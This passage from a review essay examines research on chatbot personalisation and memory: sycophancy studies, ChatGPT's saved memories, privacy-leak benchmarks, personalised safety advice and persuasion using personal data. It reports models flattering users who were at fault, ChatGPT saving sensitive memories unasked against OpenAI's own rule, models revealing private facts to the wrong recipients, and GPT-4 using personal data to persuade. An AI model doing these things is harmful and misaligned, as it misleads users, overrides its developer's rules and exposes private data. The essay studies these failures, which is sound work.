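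Survey evidence looks more favourable to personalisation. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. Those who considered their chatbot more personalised also trusted it more. But the survey recorded impressions only once, and *PRISM-X* showed that people tend to call a response personalised when they like it, so trust could easily have made the chatbot seem personalised, rather than the reverse.

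The survey results may also explain why warmth and understanding are hard to tell apart. The researchers wrote separate questions about whether the chatbot understands feelings, whether it shares them, and whether it seems human. The answers did not separate into three groups, so the researchers combined the questions into one quality called "humanlikeness". If users experience all three as one thing, a chatbot that acts more human can get higher empathy ratings without understanding the person any better.

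Researchers have shown that a profile changes the wording of a model's responses, but none of this is direct evidence that personal data makes people feel better understood. Testing that would take an experiment in which users rate the empathy of the same model, given the same instructions, with and without their data. The randomised trials came closest, and found no effect of memory on closeness or liking.

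### Tone and claims in nine models

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measures changes in a model's wording separately from changes in its positions. Affective alignment covers emotional validation, warmth and deference. Epistemic independence means keeping to a position, or questioning the user's assumptions, whoever the user is. Kelley and Riedl argue that personalisation should ideally change only affective alignment.

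They generated 500 imaginary users by drawing age, gender, education, employment, income level, intelligence and personality traits at random, and had GPT-4o turn each set into a short self-description. Nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, answered the same requests with and without one of these profiles. They received no instruction on how to use it. The requests came from five datasets:

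- 250 open-ended requests for personal advice.
- 250 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In all of these, readers blamed the person asking.
- 100 debate topics, on which the model first argued for a position and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed.
- 250 scenarios in which something the user wants now conflicts with a long-term goal.
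- Law and philosophy questions with one correct answer, to which the user confidently gave a wrong one.

For the first three datasets, GPT-4o mini compared the personalised response with the generic one and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. A result of 50% means no difference. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Dataset | Quality | Personalised response showed more of it |
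|---|---|---|
| Advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Advice | Hedging | 70.0% |
| Advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Reddit conflicts | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Reddit conflicts | Hedging | 68.3% |
| Reddit conflicts | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Reddit conflicts | Responsibility placed on the user | 50.3% |
| Debate, user agrees | Openness to the user's position | 68.1% |
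| Debate, user disagrees | Openness to the user's position | 72.6% |

A user profile made responses more validating and more tentative in both kinds of advice. The percentages measure how often a difference appeared, not how large it was, since one extra sympathetic phrase may be enough to win a comparison.

The effect of a user profile on models' claims varied by task. Models with a profile were much more likely to challenge the framing of an advice question, and they were more open to the user's side in debates. In the Reddit conflicts, they blamed the user about as much as they did without a profile. On the law and philosophy questions, a profile did not systematically make models more likely to accept the wrong answer.

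### Adviser or social peer

Kelley and Riedl explain this pattern by the role the model takes on. They borrow a distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955 between changing your mind because someone has given you information and changing it because you want to be accepted. When the model acts as an adviser, the profile gives it information for diagnosing the problem. If a user whose profile describes a blunt and impatient person asks why colleagues avoid them, the model may answer that the colleagues are not the problem. When the model acts as a peer in a debate, the profile makes the relationship more prominent, and the model concedes points to preserve it.

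The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the role alone. The advice questions and the debates differ in subject and format, and the judge applied different criteria to each. The model was also an adviser in the Reddit conflicts, yet the profile did not lead it to challenge the user more there. This may be because those requests described the situation, while the open-ended ones were bare questions. If so, a profile would matter most when the model has little other context.

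The openness measure also reflects tone more than its name suggests. The judge's instructions defined the more open response as the one with more words like "might" and "perhaps", more questions and more acknowledgements. In the advice datasets, very similar wording counted as hedging, which Kelley and Riedl classify as affective. A model can therefore count as more open for saying "you raise a fair point, though I still think biofuels are sustainable", even if its position hasn't changed.

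In a longer test, two copies of Qwen3 235B argued for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other attacking it, while a judge recorded when the defender switched sides. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not make it switch more often, and if anything it switched slightly less (p = 0.07). The defender switched more often only when the researchers also told the attacker to argue from personal experience, with stories about family, work and feelings. The published coefficient corresponds to odds of switching about 2.4 times as high as with ordinary arguments.

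The scenarios about long-term goals gave the same result. A profile alone made no difference, while personal appeals made the odds of the model siding with the user's immediate wish about 4.6 times as high. Kelley and Riedl count these scenarios as peer interactions, although the model was told to help a client reach a goal, which sounds more like an adviser's job.

These results show that a model may yield to a moving story, but not that it yields because it has data about the person telling it. The evidence that a profile alone weakens a model's positions is therefore mostly that the model uses more tentative wording.

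### Input length and demographics

A profile also makes the input longer, and length alone can change a model's behaviour. To check for this, Kelley and Riedl repeated the debate test on Qwen3 235B with four kinds of added text.

| Added text | More open when the user agreed | More open when the user disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Washington, DC | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Demographics only | 74.3% | 83.5% |
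| Full profile, third person | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| Full profile, first person | 78.5% | 84.5% |

The description of Washington was about as long as a full profile but had no effect, so length does not explain the profile's effect, at least for this model and for texts of around 136 words. One or two sentences giving the user's age, gender, education, employment and social class produced 85% of the full profile's effect when the user agreed and 97% when the user disagreed. These figures suggest that demographics account for most of the effect, although Kelley and Riedl conclude that demographics alone do not explain it.

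The models seem to have responded mainly to being told that they were talking to a particular person. The profiles were random and unrelated to the debate topics, so the extra openness cannot have come from a better grasp of what the user needed. The profiles' content did have some influence. A separate model rated each profile from 1 to 5 for how much that person would want validation, and each additional point multiplied the odds of a more open response by about 1.8.

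### Two weeks of real conversations

Random profiles are a poor substitute for what an assistant learns about someone over time. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected real chat histories from 38 American university students, who used the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. On average they sent 90 messages, and their conversations ran to about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then added these histories to new requests and looked for two kinds of sycophancy.

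Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user, such as telling someone they did nothing wrong when they did. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, such as explaining an issue from a conservative angle to a conservative and from a liberal angle to a liberal. A model can do this without praising or agreeing with the user.

To test for agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues used ten conflicts from the same Reddit forum, again choosing posts in which readers had blamed the poster. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. Five models answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile, which summarized the student's personality in up to 20 sentences. As a control, they also answered after unrelated synthetic conversations as long as a student's history. The table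 shows the rate of sycophantic responses without context, and the change in percentage points with each type of context. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Synthetic conversations | User's history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
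| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |

The largest increase, which Jain and colleagues write as "+45%", is a rise of 45 percentage points, taking Gemini's rate from 30% to about 75%. A relative increase of 45% would take it only to about 44%. The 45-point estimate applies to participants who were neither men nor liberals, and averaging over all 38 participants gives about 42 points.

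GPT-4.1 mini's increase looks modest only because the model already approved of the user often. Without context, it gave critical answers 27% of the time, and adding the memory profile reduced these by about 60%. The profile reduced critical answers by 64% for Gemini and 51% for Claude.

Reddit's verdicts may not fit the conflicts the models judged. Reddit's readers judged long, detailed posts, some of them about romantic partners, but the researchers had a model shorten these and turn partners into friends. In one rewritten version, someone wants a few quiet evenings at home after work, and many people would say that this person did nothing wrong. Some of the 30% to 73% of answers that approved without context may therefore have been right. However, this does not explain why the answers changed when context was added. The conflicts were not the students' own, so a summary of a student's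 personality had no bearing on who was at fault, and a consistent model would have given the same verdict with or without it.

### Why unrelated conversations raised agreement

Three of the five models became more approving after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. Jain and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. These conversations consist of a chatbot cheerfully doing what it was asked, thousands of words at a time, and models may imitate this even when a question calls for criticism. Very long inputs can also weaken a model's usual behaviour. Llama 4 Scout sometimes wrote nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of its synthetic contexts and 38% of its real ones.

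For Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, most of the effect of a long history did not come from personal data. Gemini's increase was only 2.5 points larger with a student's history than with unrelated text, and GPT-4.1 mini's was slightly smaller with the history. Kelley and Riedl's text about Washington had no such effect, but it was hundreds of times shorter.

Memory profiles are short, so length cannot explain their much larger effect. But unlike the raw histories, they came with an instruction to respond based on the user's personality. Jain and colleagues suspect that instructions to personalise may matter more than the data. As in the DeepMind trial, separating the two would take a further test, such as giving the model another student's profile. The researchers did check whether models agreed more with students whose personality the models had described accurately. The two models tested did not,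 which again suggests that the presence of a profile matters more than its accuracy.

GPT-4o judged the responses and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The comparison with human annotators covered responses generated with a history or no context, but none generated with a memory profile, the condition with the largest effects.

The five models all date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. GPT-5.1, the most recent of the five, showed no significant rise with either a history or a profile, though a combined analysis of all context types estimated a rise of about six points with a profile. The large increases occurred in particular models with one simple way of writing memories, so they may not apply to a current assistant. The difference between models shows that a system can have a user's profile without becoming much more approving.

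### Mirroring a viewpoint takes information

In the test of perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students compared explanations written with and without their history, and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own political views.

On average, the history made no significant difference to how closely explanations matched the student's views, but it did when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. The researchers asked each model to describe the student's views, and the students rated these descriptions. Students rated GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. When a description was very accurate, the history brought explanations closer to the student's views than when the model could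 infer nothing, by about 0.25 points with GPT-4.1 mini and about 0.4 points with Claude.

The two kinds of sycophancy therefore require different amounts of information about the user. Nearly everyone likes to hear that they were right, so a model can approve of a user it knows nothing about. But it needs evidence of a user's politics to match them. Many of the students' conversations were about statistics, cooking or coursework and contained little such evidence. An assistant with years of someone's messages would have much more.

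### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people do not discount even strongly approving answers. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit conflicts in which readers had blamed the person asking, and the models sided with that person in 51% of cases. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people.

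In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with Reddit's readers that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants in all three experiments then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

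| Experiment | Effect on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, as expected when people already have a firm opinion, but a difference of a whole point after one conversation is still substantial. The experiments compared approval with a less approving or openly critical reply, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They also measured only intentions, straight after the conversation, and did not track who later apologised.

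Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with two of the three experiments, reports that people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality. These responses also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be one reason people became less willing to make amends. A developer who trains on ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less inclined to apologise, the same danger that appeared with fine-tuning in *PRISM-X*.

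The first experiment also varied style independently of content. Replies were either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like, and each style came in an affirming and a critical version. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to repair the relationship. This is the best evidence in this section that a reply's tone can be separated from its claims. A warm reply that told people they were wrong did not leave them feeling significantly more in the right than a neutral one did, although Kelley and Riedl worry that users may take a warm and tentative answer for agreement even when it disagrees. Making a sycophantic model sound less friendly would therefore probably not solve the problem.

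Cheng and colleagues did not give their models any stored data about participants, so their results concern sycophancy in general. They found that approval from a model can harm users, and Jain and colleagues found that a profile can make some models more approving. Personalisation is therefore likely to cause harm wherever a profile makes a model more approving, although the two studies involved different people and models.

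### When the user's perspective should change the answer

People often need answers adapted to their perspective. Participants in *SENSE-7* valued being understood above everything else, and advice that ignores a person's aims is bad. The question is which parts of an answer the user's data should be allowed to change.

Probability theory gives a usable rule. Let C be a claim that the answer depends on, E the evidence about the situation, and U the data about the user. The user's data should change the model's confidence in C only as far as

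P(C | E, U) differs from P(C | E)

User data should change a model's confidence in a claim only if the data is evidence about that claim. Suppose a wound is equally likely to be infected or not, and the user says that it looks infected. If the user is a nurse who correctly identifies 80% of infected wounds and 80% of uninfected ones, the model should raise its confidence from 0.5 to 0.8. If the profile instead records that the user dislikes being contradicted, confidence should stay at 0.5, because people who dislike contradiction are no more likely to have infected wounds.

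In one personal-advice example from Jain and colleagues, two friends are stranded at a French airport for 17 hours. Only one has a visa, and that friend leaves to sleep at a hotel while the other stays in a noisy hall without seats. A memory that the friend who left has an illness made dangerous by lack of sleep is relevant and could reasonably change the verdict. A memory that this friend is independent and conscientious makes an approving answer easier to write but is irrelevant to the verdict, though it may still affect how the model words its criticism.

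Goals and values differ from claims because the user has the final say about them. If someone cares more about family than about a career, a model can weigh a job offer accordingly without conceding anything. This is harder when the user wants two incompatible things. In Kelley and Riedl's scenarios, for instance, a user may want to train as hard as possible and also avoid injury. Going along with the user's immediate wish looks like respect for their preferences, but it can defeat the goal they wanted help with.

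Hedging can change an answer's tone or what it claims. "You might want to call her" makes the same recommendation as "call her", more politely, but "you might have hurt her" expresses less certainty than "you hurt her". If there is strong evidence that the user hurt her, hedging to suit a sensitive user misinforms them. A judge that counts words like "might" cannot tell these cases apart, so an evaluation has to measure what a reader would conclude from the answer.

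The rule is harder to apply to political explanations. A model asked to explain one possible immigration policy can give many accurate answers, and it can pick one the user will like without saying anything false. The user loses out only if, over many answers, they never see a good argument for another view. Jain and colleagues therefore treat how much mirroring is too much as a value judgement, and suggest that some mirroring may be welcome in personal advice but inappropriate in politics.

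When a user is in conflict with someone else, the assistant's stored data comes only from the user, a further problem that better memory cannot fix. After months of conversations, the assistant may have a detailed record of the user's reasons, worries and past grievances, but only the user's account of the other person. The more closely it follows that record, the more its responses need to account for what the other person would say.

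## ChatGPT's stored memories and the user's control over them

ChatGPT's memory feature has changed twice since it was launched in April 2024, so studies of it do not all describe the same system.

### From conversation to memory to prompt

According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current version, the original system kept a list of saved memories, short notes that the model wrote during a conversation, typically after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles memories from past conversations without an explicit request. The 2026 version builds on this process and also revises memories as time passes. After July, for example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that they went.

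A memory passes through four steps on its way into a response:

1. Extraction: the system turns conversations into statements about the user.
2. Storage: saved memories stay in a list, separate from the chats they came from. The newer system maintains a broader summary and can still consult the chats.
3. Retrieval: when a request arrives, ChatGPT looks for relevant context if this is likely to improve the response. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources.
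4. Insertion: the software adds the retrieved text to the model's input. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, describe placing memories in front of the conversation as the popular method.

This is prompt-based personalisation. Separately, OpenAI may train future models on chats and memories from personal accounts, unless the user turns that setting off.

The redesign made ChatGPT better at using what it stores, according to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the rate of following known preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Long-term accuracy, which seems to cover questions whose answers change over time, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses a stored fact correctly, but not whether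 the user wanted it stored.

### What 2,050 saved memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined memories from real accounts. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, requested their data and donated it to the study. Sixty-five of them had a total of 2,050 saved memories.

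The data come from a larger collection that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues gathered between July 2025 and January 2026, before the redesign, and described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). Dash and colleagues also counted only the notes that the model wrote with its memory tool, so they probably missed whatever the early version of dreaming had compiled in the background.

The researchers report that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without being asked. They searched the message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases. The search will have missed some requests, because people can ask in other words and the terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The 96% figure also fits poorly with OpenAI's description of a system that relied on strong cues. But even if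 the search missed ten requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created more than half of the memories without being asked. In one example, it saved a memory after a user said that they preferred work-life balance.

GPT-4o labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data under the GDPR. This is almost certainly too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a memory attached to someone's account nearly always qualifies. The figure is more useful as a rough estimate of the share of memories with an identifying detail, such as a name or an economic circumstance.

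GPT-4o also found data from the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and ethnicity, in 7% of memories. This smaller figure is more troubling because OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 memories were sensitive, but the search found only 84 requests of any kind, so at least 60 sensitive memories had no detected request. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants. The labels are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

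According to the paper, 52% of memories contain psychological information. Most are less intrusive than the term suggests. Nearly three quarters of them record a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Without those, an assistant would have little to personalise with. Others are intimate, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly in career decisions.

The researchers also describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said, but the figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. It falls to 47% if the comparison covers only the message that triggered the memory. Shared words do not guarantee shared meaning, and a mistake repeated from an earlier memory would count as grounded.

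In a more direct test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", for instance, ChatGPT stored a memory that they like Nirvana. Some of the 9% may be accurate, because GPT-4o could not see files users had uploaded. Most memories seem faithful to the conversation, but a user with 50 of them might have four or five that are not.

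Dash and colleagues also trained models to imitate how ChatGPT extracts memories and applied them to messages that had not triggered one. The share of memories with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The models matched ChatGPT only roughly, but a system that processes whole conversations in the background may well collect more sensitive information than one that saves memories only when a message triggers it.

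### What people want and what their chatbots do

In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues at Cornell Tech, the University of Utah and Stanford compared the personalisation people want with how their own chatbots behave. In spring 2025, they asked 1,200 Americans which everyday questions a chatbot should give personalised answers to. Personalisation was wanted by 66% for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and by 21% for help with Python code. Another 800 people, half using ChatGPT and half Gemini, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and returned the answers. At the time, Gemini personalised its answers using the user's Google search history instead of a list of memories.

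Seven of the questions each asked for five recommendations, such as films or haircuts. Wang and colleagues measured personalisation as the average share of a person's recommendations that fell outside the five most common answers. By this measure, both chatbots generally personalised more than people wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps, where they personalised less.

Two people without any stored data can receive different film recommendations by chance, and the measure wrongly counts this as personalisation. It also compares a share of recommendations with a share of people. If 40% of people want personalised film recommendations, it does not follow that 40% of recommended films should be unusual.

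ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. In these cases, ChatGPT either didn't tailor its recommendations to the user or tailored them incorrectly.

Real accounts also gave very different results from a common laboratory test, which states the user's identity in the prompt. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini always recommended *Black Panther*. Of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, only one received that recommendation. The laboratory test can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a deployed assistant stereotypes its users, and can also hide the assistant's failure to adapt where people would like it to.

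### Whether memory increases autonomy

Kirk and colleagues listed autonomy among the possible benefits of personalisation. This could mean that users feel in control, that they have controls that work, or that they would endorse the results on reflection. One can be true without the others, since users may feel in control when the settings do little, or may never open settings that work well.

Participants in *PRISM-X* rated six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy, using a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers to the three questions were highly correlated, so *PRISM-X* combines them into one score. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or rate responses, averaged 74.2 on this combined score. Passive methods, which infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits, averaged 52.5. Participants rated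 passive methods lower on comfort and autonomy than on usefulness, and they judged chat history in particular to be useful but bad for autonomy.

The survey asked about methods in general, and people may feel differently about a product they use every day. Still, dreaming is a passive method that works from chat history, so OpenAI has improved ChatGPT's memory by relying more on a source that people consider useful but feel less control over.

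ChatGPT offers many memory controls. Users can read and correct a summary of their memories, delete items, and open some of the sources behind a response. OpenAI also explains what remains stored after each action.

| Action | What remains |
|---|---|
| Turning Memory off | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Choosing "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email that contains the information |
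| Deleting a chat | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Deleting a saved memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Disconnecting an app | Past conversations that used its content |

To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the original chat, any files and any connected apps. The summary may also leave out details that ChatGPT can use, and the sources listed under a response may be incomplete, so users cannot correct everything that affects ChatGPT's answers. The simplest strong control is a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", which neither uses nor creates memories.

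In Wang and colleagues' study, 68% of the ChatGPT users had not heard of its memory, including 55% of those who had memories stored. Asking ChatGPT directly, which OpenAI suggests as one way to review memories, was unreliable in 2025. It told 39% of the people who had entered their name in its settings that it did not know their name. One participant reported that none of the saved memories about them was true.

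Whether users endorse personalisation on reflection is the hardest thing to test. After reading their stored memories, 23% of participants wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% thought they might, yet 91% planned to keep using memory. By the end of the study, after seeing the personalised answers, only 26% chose to keep personalisation on. For Gemini, the figure fell from 92% to 27%.

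Wang and colleagues interpret this as people changing their minds once they saw how much the chatbots personalised. They may be right, but every participant had been told to turn personalisation on for the study, so some may only have been returning to their usual settings. A small payment also swayed people's choices about privacy. Of those with stored memories, 21% shared them with the researchers without payment, and 44% did so when offered $0.40.

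The existing evidence supports the claim that people feel more in control when they tell a system their preferences than when it infers them. It does not establish that memory increases autonomy. A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant with or without memory and ask them weeks later whether they still agreed with the decisions it had helped them make.

### Private facts in the wrong message

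A user who has read a memory still cannot tell where it will reappear. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting. For example, a diagnosis belongs in a message to a doctor but not in a loan application. CIMemories tests whether models can make this distinction.

Mireshghallah and colleagues generated ten imaginary people with an average of 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. They paired each person with about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. For each task, a model received all the person's facts and wrote a message to the recipient. GPT-5 judged which facts were necessary and which were inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoint of three types of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the labels on which all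 three agreed. Another model then checked which facts each message revealed.

The benchmark has two scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed inappropriately at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
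| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation rate of 69.1% does not mean that most messages leaked something. Rare leaks add up over many messages. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in each message, the probability that it appears at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

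With p = 0.25% and n = 40, this is about 10%. GPT-5's violation rate rose similarly, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% only when the researchers also counted five attempts at each task. Real users normally send one version and can read it first, so 9.6% is closer to ordinary use. For someone with 147 stored facts, a 9.6% rate could still mean that as many as 14 reach a person who should not have them.

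GPT-5 was better at choosing the relevant subject than at choosing the relevant facts within it. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since it supplied the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the released dataset because many of its labels are missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The models in the test received every fact about a person, while ChatGPT retrieves only context that seems relevant. Retrieval should keep some private facts out of the prompt, although models asked to pick relevant attributes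 usually pick too many.

Training a model to be more helpful can make leaks worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after fine-tuning and found that they became less able to tell necessary facts from inappropriate ones. A model that has learned to use its memory as fully as possible may, for instance, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Personal facts that make advice safer

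Withholding personal facts from a model can also do harm. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner of five years may need a different answer if they are depressed or at risk of self-harm. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, introduces a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure this effect. It has 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other high-stakes subjects, taken from Reddit posts or written by a model. Six models answered each question with and without a profile of up to ten attributes, including age, profession, mental health and current emotion.

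The profile raised the average safety rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. The rating combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the advice fits the user's circumstances. A model without the profile can hardly do well on fit, so the rating partly rewards personalisation itself. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because if the overall rating is a simple average of the three, fit alone would have to rise by 3.6 points on a scale that spans only 4. The benchmark cannot show that people would come to less harm, because it rates only the text of the answers and no one followed the advice.

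Dash and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result with a tool that removes personal details from a message before the user sends it. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 messages, two annotators judged that about nine in ten rewritten messages still got an equally useful answer. The studies are compatible because most everyday questions have an answer that suits nearly everyone, while PENGUIN contains only questions where the asker's situation matters. An assistant therefore needs sensitive facts only occasionally, though they may matter a great deal when it does.

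One way to learn a user's relevant attributes is to ask. Wu and colleagues designed RAISE, a system that works out which attributes matter most for a question, asks the user about them, and stops once it has enough to answer safely. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety ratings by up to 31.6%. Asking takes the user some effort, but it is an active method in the sense of *PRISM-X*, and it doesn't require the assistant to have stored the user's mental health history. However, a person in crisis may not answer, or may not answer truthfully.

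### Who sets the limits

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a preprint by Kirk and colleagues written before most assistants had a memory, proposes a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. National or supranational rules set the outer limits, model providers add their own, and users can personalise freely within both. All three tiers already apply to ChatGPT's memory, and the evidence suggests a problem with each.

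US law prohibits housing and credit advertisements that target people by protected characteristics such as sex or race. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women. Preliminary evidence suggested that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. It is unclear whether laws written for advertisements apply to a chatbot's recommendations.

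OpenAI has a rule against saving sensitive information unasked, but ChatGPT saved dozens of such memories in a sample of 65 people. Even with Memory off, ChatGPT may also use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and users cannot turn this off. PENGUIN gives some support to this exception, since facts about self-harm and mental health are among those that could make an answer safer. But the exception leaves OpenAI rather than the user to decide when safety outweighs privacy.

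Letting users decide more would accommodate their different preferences. When Wang and colleagues asked people to write instructions about when a chatbot should personalise, 22% wanted it kept out of work topics and 9% wanted it only there, so no default can satisfy both groups. Black participants were more worried than White participants about both stereotyped and generic answers, so neither turning personalisation on nor turning it off is clearly safe for them. But many people could not clearly state their preferences, and most did not know that the memory feature existed. Wang and colleagues conclude that individual settings are not enough, and that researchers and regulators need to see what companies store and how they use it.

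In the Self-Portrait study, Dash and colleagues could compare OpenAI's rule with its practice because the exported data recorded each saved memory and the message that triggered it. This comparison would be harder with a summary that ChatGPT continually rewrites from many conversations and that may omit some of what ChatGPT can use.

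## Political persuasion with personal data

A company or campaign that holds data about someone could use it to change that person's mind. Kirk and colleagues listed targeted persuasion among the ways personalisation could harm society. The worry predates chatbots, and much of it goes back to claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica matched political messages to individual voters, a practice known as microtargeting, in the US presidential election and the UK's EU referendum of 2016.

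Chatbots can change people's views on political questions, and they can write a separate argument for each person they talk to. To find out whether personal data makes them more persuasive, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the data.

### Ten-minute debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, made this comparison with 900 Americans. Each participant debated a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers picked the topic and the participant's side at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to be more persuasive.

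Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent's side afterward, relative to a debate with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
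| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% means that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). It does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2% more people.

This figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the second effect, and the odds were about 49% higher with the data (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The difference was only just significant (P = 0.04), which implies a 95% interval for the increase of roughly 2% to 117%, so the data may have barely changed the odds or may have doubled them.

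Participants also had to argue for a side they might not believe in. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move toward the side they had defended. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves. As in the DeepMind trial, the model received the data together with the instruction to use it, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

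### Three ways of personalising

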